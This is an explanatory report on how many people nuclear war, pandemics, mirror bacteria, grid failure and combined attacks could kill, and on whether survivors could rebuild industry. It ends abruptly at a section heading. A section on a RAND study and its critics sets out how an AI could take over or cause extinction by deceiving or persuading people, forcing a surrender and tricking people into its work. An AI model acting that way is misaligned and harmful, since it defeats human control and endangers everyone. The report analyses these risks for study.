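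## How many people each kind of catastrophe could kill

Physical models give a second way to estimate how many people would survive a nuclear war. Researchers have simulated the fires, smoke, weather and harvests, and in their results hunger kills far more people than the bombs do. Engineered germs and long power failures are harder to model, so estimates for them rely more on history and guesswork.

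### Bombs, fallout and soot

A nuclear explosion kills people nearby with heat, blast and radiation. An explosion close to the ground also throws up debris, some of which falls back within a day as highly radioactive fallout. Contamination would be worst near the targets, but some radioactive material would travel much further. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation of a small nuclear conflict in which about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material attached to soot eventually landed in the Southern Hemisphere.

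Soot matters more for the death toll. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, absorbing sunlight and leaving the ground darker, colder and drier. Smoke from recent forest fires in Canada and Australia rose this high and circled the world for months. It contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war researchers usually model.

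The best-known famine estimates come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and others. The team combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock (Robock, Xia and Mian 2026, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*). They studied six wars, each lasting a week. Five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth pits the United States and its allies against Russia, with strikes on China too.

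| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities and industry | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250, more powerful | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250, more powerful still | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

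The last column is based on how many people the remaining food could feed. It assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else nothing. The model uses a world population of 6.7 billion, the figure for 2010. In every case, hunger threatens between 9 and 18 times as many people as the weapons kill.

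In the smallest war, world output of the main crops falls by about 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. In the largest, it falls by about 90% after three or four years, as farmland cools by up to 16°C. For comparison, the planet was on average about 5°C cooler during the last ice age. A separate study of maize, reported by PreventionWeb, found losses of 7% for the smallest war and 80% for the largest. It assumed the same amounts of soot, so it supports the crop modelling but is not evidence that that much soot would rise.

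Robock and colleagues now put the famine deaths from the largest war at about 6 billion, roughly the same share of the population as before, because the population has grown. They think current models probably underestimate the harm, because the models leave out the loss of transport, fertilizer, seeds and social order, as well as fallout and damage to the ozone layer. Ozone damage adds little to the direct toll. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the smallest war would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. The added ultraviolet light could also harm crops, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

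### How much soot would rise

Most researchers agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the dispute to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city. In a firestorm, many fires merge and the rising heat draws in air from all sides, lifting smoke very high. An ordinary fire spreads with the wind and doesn't lift its smoke nearly as high.

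In 2018, Jon Reisner and others at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. Robock and several colleagues objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel, the wind was too strong and the simulation ended too early. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds, which helps smoke rise.

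The Los Alamos group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* that they had run more simulations with different amounts of fuel, and that their wind of 2.4 metres per second was gentle enough for a firestorm. They also argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere would do so early. They agreed that no firestorm had formed, but thought one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They conceded that the question of water vapour needed more research.

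That concession now looks important because later simulations found that moisture lifts smoke much higher. A relative humidity of about 50% can be enough to put soot into the stratosphere, and most of the world is at least that humid for most of the year. The researchers concluded that dry simulations, such as the Los Alamos one, are unsuitable for studying how high a firestorm lifts its smoke. This is a serious problem for the low estimates if firestorms form, but it doesn't show whether concrete cities would burn that way.

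Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have mostly been divided by employer since the 1980s. University scientists have tended to find that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, which implies that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker. Scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, have tended to doubt that the cooling would be severe. Ross is more critical of the laboratories but accepts that some doubts about the university research are reasonable. These motives are a reason to check both sides' assumptions, but they aren't evidence about how a modern city would burn.

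The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee ran no models, left out fallout, and did not estimate how many people particular wars would kill. It found that uncertainty was greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about how people would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide to those a nuclear war would start, because building materials and safety standards have changed.

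The committee also thought some earlier studies had assumed too large a war. Some assumed a country would use all its warheads, whereas about half is more likely. The committee's own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the famine study. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases.

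If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 of them on cities would produce roughly 68 million tonnes. If half hit remote bases and missile silos instead and started few fires, the total would be about 34 million tonnes, close to the case in which 2.1 billion people go without food. It would be lower still if cities burn as poorly as the Los Alamos group expects. The hundreds of millions of direct deaths are therefore much more certain than the billions from famine. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

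### What governments could do about the famine

The death toll also depends heavily on what governments do after the war. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would go without food if trade stopped. Yet the world would still produce enough for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food evenly between countries.

With 150 million tonnes of soot, sharing alone would not be enough. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues calculated in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* that, without trade or any other measures, 15% of people could still receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month. Each row below adds to the measures in the row above.

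| Measures | People fed without trade | People fed with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Waste less, and redirect some animal feed and biofuel crops to people | 29% | 52% |
| Ration stored food, and feed people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Produce emergency foods on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

Food stocks help most if governments save them for the coldest years instead of letting people use them up in the first year. The emergency foods include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. The plan also needs 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, nearly the area of Mexico. Without trade, these foods feed an extra 17% of people if governments also ration their stocks, but only 11% if they don't.

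Rivers and colleagues work mainly at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops and promotes such foods, so they have an interest in showing that the foods work. But they acknowledge that their model leaves out continued fighting, migration, hoarding and economic collapse, and they treat the percentages as an upper bound on the number of survivors. The 109% shows that feeding everyone is physically possible, but it would be a very optimistic forecast for a world that had just fought a nuclear war.

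Trade would probably shrink even if governments tried to keep it going. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each country's exports fall in proportion to its harvest. With 37 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, most countries in the model lose 50% to 100% of their food imports, mainly because the big exporters are hit hardest. The model leaves out export bans, which governments have often imposed after much smaller shocks.

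The cold would damage farming most at high northern latitudes. With 27 million tonnes of soot, food production from crops and fishing would fall by 30% to 86% in China, Russia, the United States, France, North Korea and Britain. It would fall by less than 10% in India, Pakistan and Israel, not counting the direct damage from the war. With 150 million tonnes, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people after two years. Australia would do much better, because wheat supplies about half of its calories and its wheat harvest holds up in the model. That result is less certain than it looks, because the model treats all wheat as spring wheat. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both countries would probably receive many refugees.

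### Pandemics and mirror bacteria

A pandemic leaves farms and power lines intact, but it can spread to every country. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The same share today would be between 80 and 400 million people. *Extinction of the human species* includes an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. But disease has rarely wiped out a whole species. It contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

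The number of survivors depends on how many people catch the disease as well as how deadly it is. If *N* is the population, *a* the share of people infected and *f* the share of infected people who die, the number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *a* × *f*).

In a population of 8 billion, a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 survivors. If 1% of people escaped infection, about 81 million would survive, and 80 million would survive even if the disease killed everyone it infected. When lethality is already this high, isolation affects the number of survivors much more than a further increase in lethality does.

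Islands and remote settlements could therefore serve as refuges if they closed their borders in time. A germ that spread for a long time before causing symptoms could still reach them, because people would carry it there before anyone knew it existed. A fast and obvious germ would give more warning, but it could keep so many people from work that food, water and power supplies failed. According to the review, most researchers consider it very unlikely that a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself. One pair of researchers calls the risk from engineered germs extremely low, while Ord puts it at 3.3%.

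Mirror bacteria could be harder to keep out. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same set. A bacterium built from the opposite set might escape the predators that limit ordinary bacteria and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making one, because it could spread widely and cause lethal infections.

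If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, closing an island's border to travellers might not protect it, since the bacteria could also arrive in soil or on wild animals. People who avoided infection could still lose their crops and livestock. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and there is no sound basis for estimating a death toll. The danger depends on whether such an organism could find enough food to grow outside a laboratory and whether living things really have little defence against it.

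### A long failure of the electricity grid

A solar storm, a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere or coordinated cyberattacks could disable electricity grids over large areas. A severe pandemic might too, if workers stayed at home. If the failure were worldwide and lasted for years, factories would stop making fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. Farmers could use existing stocks for about a year, and then harvests would fall further.

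Jehn and colleagues compared a grid failure with a war that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, because the typical loss of wheat is similar. In their comparison, most countries lost between 25% and 50% of their food imports after a grid failure, about half as much as after the war. Harvests fell more evenly around the world than after the war, so most countries could keep buying from the same partners.

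Jehn and colleagues do not estimate how many people would die in a grid failure. The comparable nuclear war leaves 2.1 billion people without food, but this is only a loose guide. After a grid failure, farmers would still have sunlight and normal temperatures, which would make it easier to adapt, but cities would lose their pumps, refrigerators and hospitals, and it would be hard to move food to them. The toll could plausibly reach billions, but farming communities that need little fuel or fertilizer would have a good chance of surviving, and there is no obvious way for a grid failure alone to kill everyone.

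### Whether anyone could kill the last survivors

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organization RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

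Their first scenario was nuclear war. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because the warheads could not contaminate all the usable farmland, and fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The second scenario was a pandemic. The team thought a combination of germs could probably be made to kill nearly everyone it infected, but some communities would isolate themselves. To cause extinction, the AI would then have to find and kill the people in those communities after the collapse of the industries that kept its computers running. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

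The third was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND considered this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear why anyone would need AI to carry it out. Whoever tried would have to run a huge chemical industry without others noticing and stopping it.

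To cause human extinction in any of the three scenarios, an AI would need to intend it, control key physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and keep operating without human maintenance. RAND, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), concludes that none of the three could plausibly kill everyone unless someone was deliberately trying to. Even the Aum Shinrikyo cult wanted its own several thousand members to survive.

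Critics who study existential risk think RAND used the wrong standard. They argue that a superintelligence might use methods three researchers would never think of and, more importantly, would not have to kill everyone at once. They point out that the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control by forcing a similar surrender could take as long as it liked to kill everyone, and could pay or trick people into doing the work that RAND assigns to robots. A reader of the critique replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction.

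The critics are right that the report is weak evidence about an AI takeover. Its finding is more useful for wars among people, because governments usually want their own citizens to survive, and they usually stop fighting once they have won. The critics' scenario begins when one AI system gains control of everyone, at which point power would be concentrated instead of widely held. Disorder could still make that takeover easier, so the two dangers are hard to separate completely.

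RAND also recognized that an attacker could combine methods. A germ might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered. A smaller and poorer population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If three disasters in a row each killed 99% of the people still alive, the population would fall from 8 billion to 80 million, then 800,000, then 8,000. Rodriguez guesses that extinction would probably be more likely than survival at that point.

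This multiplication assumes that the disasters strike independently, but some places are good refuges from more than one of them. Australia and New Zealand could close their borders during a pandemic and would also be among the best places to grow food in a nuclear winter. Accidental combinations would therefore probably leave more survivors than the multiplication gives. A deliberate attacker could leave fewer by striking those refuges first.

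The survivor ranges below are rough and assume a starting population of about 8 billion.

| Catastrophe | Plausible survivors | Main uncertainty | Is extinction a credible direct result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional nuclear war | About 5 billion to nearly 8 billion | How much soot reaches the stratosphere | No |
| Nuclear war between great powers | About 1 billion to 7 billion, or fewer if order breaks down | Soot, trade and emergency food | Very unlikely |
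| Natural pandemic | More than 7 billion if it resembles 1918 | How deadly a new disease could be | Very unlikely |
| Engineered pandemic | Fewer than 1 million to nearly 8 billion | Whether isolated groups escape infection | Yes, but probably only if someone pursues the survivors |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown | Whether they could thrive outside a laboratory | Possibly, even by accident |
| Worldwide grid failure lasting years | Probably billions | How much food people could grow and move | No |
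| Deliberate heating with industrial gases | Possibly none | Whether anyone could make enough without others stopping them | Yes, if someone intends it |
| Several methods used together | Possibly none | Whether the attacker could reach every refuge | Yes, if someone intends it |

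## Whether survivors could rebuild industrial society

Most disasters that disorder could cause would leave at least hundreds of millions of people alive. The survivors would have to feed themselves without modern industry before they or their descendants could rebuild it. Rodriguez has studied both problems, and several researchers have built on her estimates. She calls her work on extinction a first step, and spent about one to ten hours on each of the main questions behind it.

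### Living on what is left

Rodriguez asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation of three imagined catastrophes.

| Share of people killed | Left alive at first | Other damage | Expected to survive in the long run | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions, if civilization collapses at all | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
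| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, plus biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands after some decades | Fairly unlikely |

In the 50% case, a pandemic kills half of humanity but leaves roads, power lines and farms intact. If civilization did collapse, Rodriguez expects violent competition for food to cut the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. A commenter on her post strongly disagreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could work the better half of the farmland with the better half of the machines. They could also eat the world's roughly one billion cattle. Another commenter replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, so farms and power stations could stop even if undamaged. Rodriguez's estimate of survivors seems too low unless that fear lasted many months.

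After any of these catastrophes, survivors could live for a while on leftover supplies, such as food in shops, stored grain, medicines, tools and fuel. Rodriguez calls this the "grace period", a term she takes from Dartnell. Its length depends mainly on how many people share the supplies. For billions of survivors, her written estimate is several months to a year. But in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she said the grain would last only a week or two, so these numbers are very rough. Even if the grain would feed four billion people for only two weeks, it would feed 80 million for nearly two years. For 800,000 people, the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, but food spoils, and petrol goes off after about five years.

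Survivors would need the grace period to learn how to farm and fish. European explorers often starved in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition lost more than a hundred men in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects that more than 50 million of them would still have the skills, land and tools to feed themselves after the pandemic. Other survivors could learn from them or from books.

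A nuclear winter would make farming much harder for up to ten years, but fallout would probably leave most land usable. Rodriguez scales down an older study of a much larger war and estimates that today's American and Russian weapons could spread lethal fallout over up to 7.5% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. Abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one, and the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area about a fiftieth the size of Australia.

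With only 800,000 people left, some groups might be too small to avoid inbreeding. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. If the survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. They could find one another by lighting beacons, repairing radios and gathering at rivers or abandoned cities. One of Rodriguez's main worries is that fear of infection might lead them to avoid one another for decades.

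### How many groups would have to fail

For humanity to die out, every surviving group would have to fail. Suppose there are *g* groups, each with the same chance *p* of dying out, and that what happens to one group is independent of what happens to the others. The chance that all of them die out is then

*p*^*g*.

Rodriguez uses this formula to test how pessimistic a person has to be to expect extinction.

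| Survivors | Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 800 of 10,000 people | 99% | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 8 million | 80 of 100,000 people | 99% | 45% |
| 8 million | 8 of 1 million people | 99% | 92% |
| 800,000 | 80 of 10,000 people | 90% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 800,000 | 8 of 100,000 people | 80% | 17% |

The jump from 1 in 3,000 to 45% comes from assuming that a group of 100,000 is as fragile as a group of 10,000. If the larger group consisted of ten separate communities, each with a 99% chance of dying out, it would have a 90% chance of dying out. With 80 such groups, the chance of extinction would again be about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too high for a group of 100,000, because nearly all of them would have to fail at farming, fishing and avoiding disease.

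The weaker assumption is that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If the 800 groups live in 80 regions, and all ten groups in a region survive or die out together because they share a river and a climate, there are only 80 independent chances of survival and the risk of extinction is 45%. With eight regions, the risk is 92%.

A worldwide misfortune is more dangerous still. Imagine a 50% chance that conditions are too harsh for anyone to survive, and a 50% chance that they are slightly milder and each group has a 98% chance of dying out. Each group's risk still averages 99%, but the chance that all 800 die out rises to about 50%.

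Rodriguez says her calculations would be too optimistic if the fates of surviving groups were correlated. A nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and survivors everywhere might be too shocked or distrustful to cooperate. If only one part of Australia were habitable, a single drought or epidemic could threaten everyone. But a collapse would separate groups by ending most travel, and some would happen to have more farmers or more people immune to a disease. She thinks it is fairly safe to assume that the groups' fates would be independent if the population were small and scattered. This is plausible for storms and local epidemics, but much less plausible for a long winter or a germ that persists in wild animals.

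Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than survival somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. By the same formula, if 80,000 people live in independent groups of 1,000, extinction is more likely than survival only if each group has more than a 99.1% chance of dying out. For 8,000 people, the chance only has to exceed 91.7%. If the groups' fates are not independent, extinction could become more likely than survival at well above 80,000 survivors.

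### Whether the industrial revolution was a fluke

In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers the pessimistic case in which survivors lose both industry and farming, and their descendants have to develop them again. Farming is the easier of the two to redevelop. People in several parts of the world began it independently within about 5,000 years of one another, once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so she expects people to take it up again quickly wherever the climate allows.

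The industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This doesn't prove it was unlikely, because British methods spread so fast that no other country had time to industrialize independently. Some historians think earlier societies came close. Rome had growing trade, coal production and property rights in the first century. Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines by about 1100, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century.

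Historians disagree about what societies such as Rome and China lacked. Some think enough customers with money to spend would have led to industry sooner or later, and that these societies were just unlucky. Others think a society also needed abundant natural resources, which the European empires took from their colonies. Still others add institutions and a culture that reward invention, and perhaps Britain's unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. If industry required all of these conditions, a second industrial revolution might take far longer than the first.

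Rodriguez represents this uncertainty with an exponential distribution. If the average wait for industry after the start of farming is *m* years, the chance that a society is still waiting after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/*m*).

Her best guess for *m* is 10,000 years, roughly how long industry took to follow farming in our history. With that value, there is a 90% chance that industry would appear between 500 and 30,000 years after farming. Her pessimistic value is 90,000 years, which implies that people had only about a 10% chance of industrializing as early as they did. One industrial revolution is too little evidence to choose between these values with much confidence.

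### Coal, metal, phosphorus and the climate

Survivors would have fewer natural resources than eighteenth-century Britain, but far more finished goods.

People often worry that survivors would lack coal, because much of the most accessible coal has already been mined. Rodriguez replies that a lot remains near the surface. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons from an open pit, twice Britain's total output in 1850. But the mine uses very large machines, and survivors elsewhere would also need a way to transport the coal. Where forests grow well, people could burn charcoal instead.

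Wind and water could provide some electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, so a town of 10,000 people would need about 8,000 such windmills to live as Europeans do now. A few could power radios, pumps and a workshop. Early industry could therefore restart without much fossil fuel, but regaining modern levels of consumption would take much longer.

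Survivors could get metal more easily than the first industrial societies could. Abandoned cities contain huge amounts of refined iron and steel, some of which could last for thousands of years, and people could melt it down without mining and smelting ore. Reusing finished parts would save even more time. Engineers took two or three hundred years to develop the first precise metal screws, which they then used to make other precise machines. Survivors could take one from an old lathe. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same.

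Crops need phosphorus, and rain washes much of it off fields. Survivors could replace it on a small scale with crushed bones. Large-scale farming would require phosphate mines and sulphuric acid, and people have already taken most of the sulphur from the easily reached volcanic deposits. Pyrite, a common mineral, also contains sulphur, but extracting it is harder. Rodriguez thinks the world has enough phosphorus for several centuries. A commenter on the draft objected that people have already mined the cheapest deposits, so a poor society would have to pay much more for the rest.

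Costlier resources might only slow recovery, or they might prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that an economy has to grow faster than its population for people to escape poverty. If expensive fuel and fertilizer kept growth below that rate, each gain in output would feed more people without making anyone richer, and society could remain poor indefinitely. Rodriguez thinks the remaining resources are enough for one recovery or perhaps a few, though repeated collapses could use them up.

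She now worries more about lasting climate change than about any shortage. A nuclear winter ends within about ten years, but extreme warming from greenhouse gases could take hundreds of thousands of years to reverse. If warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, people might not be able to rebuild even with plenty of coal and scrap.

### What the survivors would still know

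Knowing that engines, vaccines and electric power are possible would give survivors a great advantage over the people who first built industry. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. About 700,000 are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance, and about 80,000 are in very dry countries, where books could last for centuries. So basic scientific knowledge would probably survive somewhere even after a very destructive war.

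Survivors may be unable to reproduce a technology even when they have an example to copy. Builders in Europe mostly lost the ability to make concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome. On one Pacific island, people forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher, and only a large group of pupils is likely to include someone better.

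Books are also a poor way to learn skills that take practice, such as surgery. Blanco and colleagues similarly argue that if people prepared stores of knowledge for a future collapse, survivors who couldn't understand the contents would have to spend years working out how to use them. AI systems might help if any still ran.

Wiblin and Harris asked Rodriguez which essential skills only a few people have. She could not find a clear example and doubts that survivors would lose many such skills unless about 99.99% of people died. Even if 99% died, plenty of chemists would remain. But she admits that she doesn't know enough about how power grids and similar systems work to be sure.

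After a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people, the population could recover in about 400 to 1,000 years. It would have to grow tenfold four times. At 2.2% a year, the fastest rate the world has ever reached, each tenfold increase would take about a century. Rodriguez estimates 240 years, which still requires growth of about 1% a year, a high rate for people without modern medicine. A village could have electricity long before the population recovered, but making advanced computer chips may require a world economy with hundreds of millions of people.

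### How Rodriguez reached 97% to 99.99%

Rodriguez estimates how long recovery would take by starting with the time humanity took to reach the first industrial revolution and adjusting it for what the survivors would inherit.

| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but more leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
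| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the catastrophe | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the best guess of 10,000 years by these speeds gives a recovery time of roughly 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic estimate of 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

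Institutions and values make the largest difference in Rodriguez's estimate. Without them, survivors would recover at about 0.5 to 9 times the original speed, and her best-guess range for recovery would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She calls this part of the estimate very speculative. She reasons that many laws, religions and political customs have outlasted buildings or machines, and that people in the Middle Ages would have advanced much faster if they had understood the scientific method.

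She then asks whether a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill everyone before they had recovered. From how long humans and their close relatives have existed, other researchers estimate that the annual risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. The chance of lasting *T* years at that risk is

(1 − 1/870,000)^*T*.

Rodriguez estimates that humanity has a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering. The high end is the chance of lasting 100 years, and the low end is the chance of lasting 33,000 years, which the formula puts at about 96% rather than 97%. If she used only the history of *Homo sapiens*, the annual extinction risk could be as high as 1 in 14,000. The same formula would then give a 9% chance of lasting 33,000 years, though her own table gives 32%. The real risk is probably well below that upper limit.

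More seriously, the calculation assumes that people always recover if they survive long enough. It counts only the risk of natural extinction, leaving out permanent poverty, lasting damage to the climate and new wars. A 10% chance of permanent stagnation would lower the estimated chance of recovery to between about 87% and 90%. If people had to wait 300,000 years for the climate to cool, their chance of surviving that long would be about 71%.

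Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after she had stopped working on it, and warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports a lower estimate from her work, a 90% to 97% chance of eventual recovery after a nuclear disaster that kills between 90% and 99.99% of people. It cautions that very little research exists and that all of it could be wrong.

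Some readers thought the draft overestimated how long recovery would take. One expected recovery within about 200 years even if people had gone back to hunting and gathering, with a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to copy the machines around them. This reader argued that most of the delay in real history came from having to invent things. Another expected most survivors to have technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years, which a third reader called incredibly optimistic.

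People disagree partly because they define recovery differently. One reader took Rodriguez to mean regaining roughly the technology of 1945, when people first built nuclear weapons. A society could reach that level centuries before it could make modern AI chips. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need not restore the same institutions and technologies, so anyone who estimates its chances should first say which functions have to return. The evidence supports a fairly high chance of regaining early industry after most catastrophes, but not a figure as precise as 97%, particularly for regaining the technology of 2026.

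### A simulation of repeated collapse

Rodriguez asks whether people would recover once, whereas civilization can collapse and restart many times in the thousand-year simulation by Blanco and colleagues. It has a level of technology, *T*, which starts at 1, and a stock of resources, *R*. In every active year,

*T*(*t* + 1) = *T*(*t*) + *r*

*R*(*t* + 1) = *R*(*t*) − *δ*,

where *r* is the growth of technology and *δ* is the amount of resources that people use. Random shocks have a fixed probability *h* each year, and every collapse cuts technology to a fraction of its previous level.

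Two of the ten imagined futures, the authoritarian "Big Brother" and the fragmented "Wild West", resemble the two sides of the dispute over who should hold AI. Resources are scarce in both futures.

| Setting | Big Brother | Wild West |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gained per active year (*r*) | 0.0020 | 0.0026 |
| Original stock of resources | 400 | 700 |
| Resources used per active year (*δ*) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
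| Annual chance of a shock (*h*) | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Technology kept after a collapse | 60% | 30% |
| Years before a restart | 40 | 70 |
| Share of original resources regained | 15% | 10% |

The team ran each future 200 times with small random changes to most of the settings, and both futures collapsed in every run. On average, Big Brother first collapsed after about 200 years and collapsed nearly ten times in total. The settings for Wild West imply a first collapse after about 370 years and around six in total. Both civilizations would be active for roughly 60% of the thousand years.

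A civilization counts as "active" if it has any resources left, even if its technology is far below the original level. If no random shocks occur, technology in Wild West rises to 2.2 times its starting level by year 467, then falls to 0.66 times the starting level when resources run out. Later resource stocks run out too soon for technology to recover from the losses. After the fifth collapse, in year 933, technology is at 6% of its starting level. Big Brother ends at about 17% after eight collapses. Neither civilization regains the technology it had before its first collapse, so the 60% figure greatly overstates how well both recover.

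These results follow almost directly from the settings, most of which are assumptions. Even without shocks, Big Brother would use up its initial stock of resources in about 333 years, so it has to collapse within the thousand years, as Wild West does. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that real societies, unlike the simulated ones, can find new resources as their technology improves.

Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, questions whether running out of resources is enough to explain a collapse. Past societies usually responded to scarcity by reorganizing work and inventing new methods, which at first made them more complex. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether centralized or fragmented societies recover better. It is more useful as a warning that survivors can restart an economy many times without rebuilding what they lost. The team suggests that people could improve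 the odds by storing seeds and practical knowledge in advance. The Svalbard vault in Norway already holds over a million seed samples.

### What bombed cities can and cannot show

Cities have often recovered quickly from severe destruction. The atomic bombs killed about a third of the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and destroyed or badly damaged most of their buildings. Yet Wiblin and Harris report that Rodriguez was surprised by how soon services returned. Some trains were running on about the second day, telephones worked by the second or third, and workers restored the water pumps within days. Surviving homes had power again in about a month. One bank reopened within days even though the bomb had killed nearly all its staff.

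Economists have found similar resilience over longer periods. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the typical Japanese city bombed by the Allies had regained its former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared districts of Vietnam that the United States had bombed more and less heavily. They found that the bombing had no lasting negative effect on local poverty rates, consumption, literacy or population density as of 2002.

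These studies compare places within one country, so they cannot detect a loss that the whole country shared. The bombed places could also get engineers, doctors and building materials from undamaged towns, national governments could pay for reconstruction, and both countries later traded with a growing world economy. Even when local experts had died, people elsewhere still knew how to rebuild a railway or a power station.

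A worldwide collapse would remove most of this help. The bombing studies show that ruined buildings and many deaths need not prevent recovery as long as the surrounding society still works. They are good evidence about recovery from a regional war, or from a great-power war that leaves some industrial countries intact, but they provide very little evidence about whether 800,000 people scattered across a world without working factories could rebuild.

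People have also improvised well without much outside help. During the war in Bosnia, civilians built generators from car parts and floated them in rivers. When Cuba lost its Soviet fuel supplies, farmers bred oxen to pull their ploughs. Both cases support Rodriguez's view that ordinary people can replace some modern technology with simpler versions. But the Bosnians used parts from foreign factories, and Cuba still had a government, schools and hospitals.

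### Why a modern collapse could be worse than ancient ones

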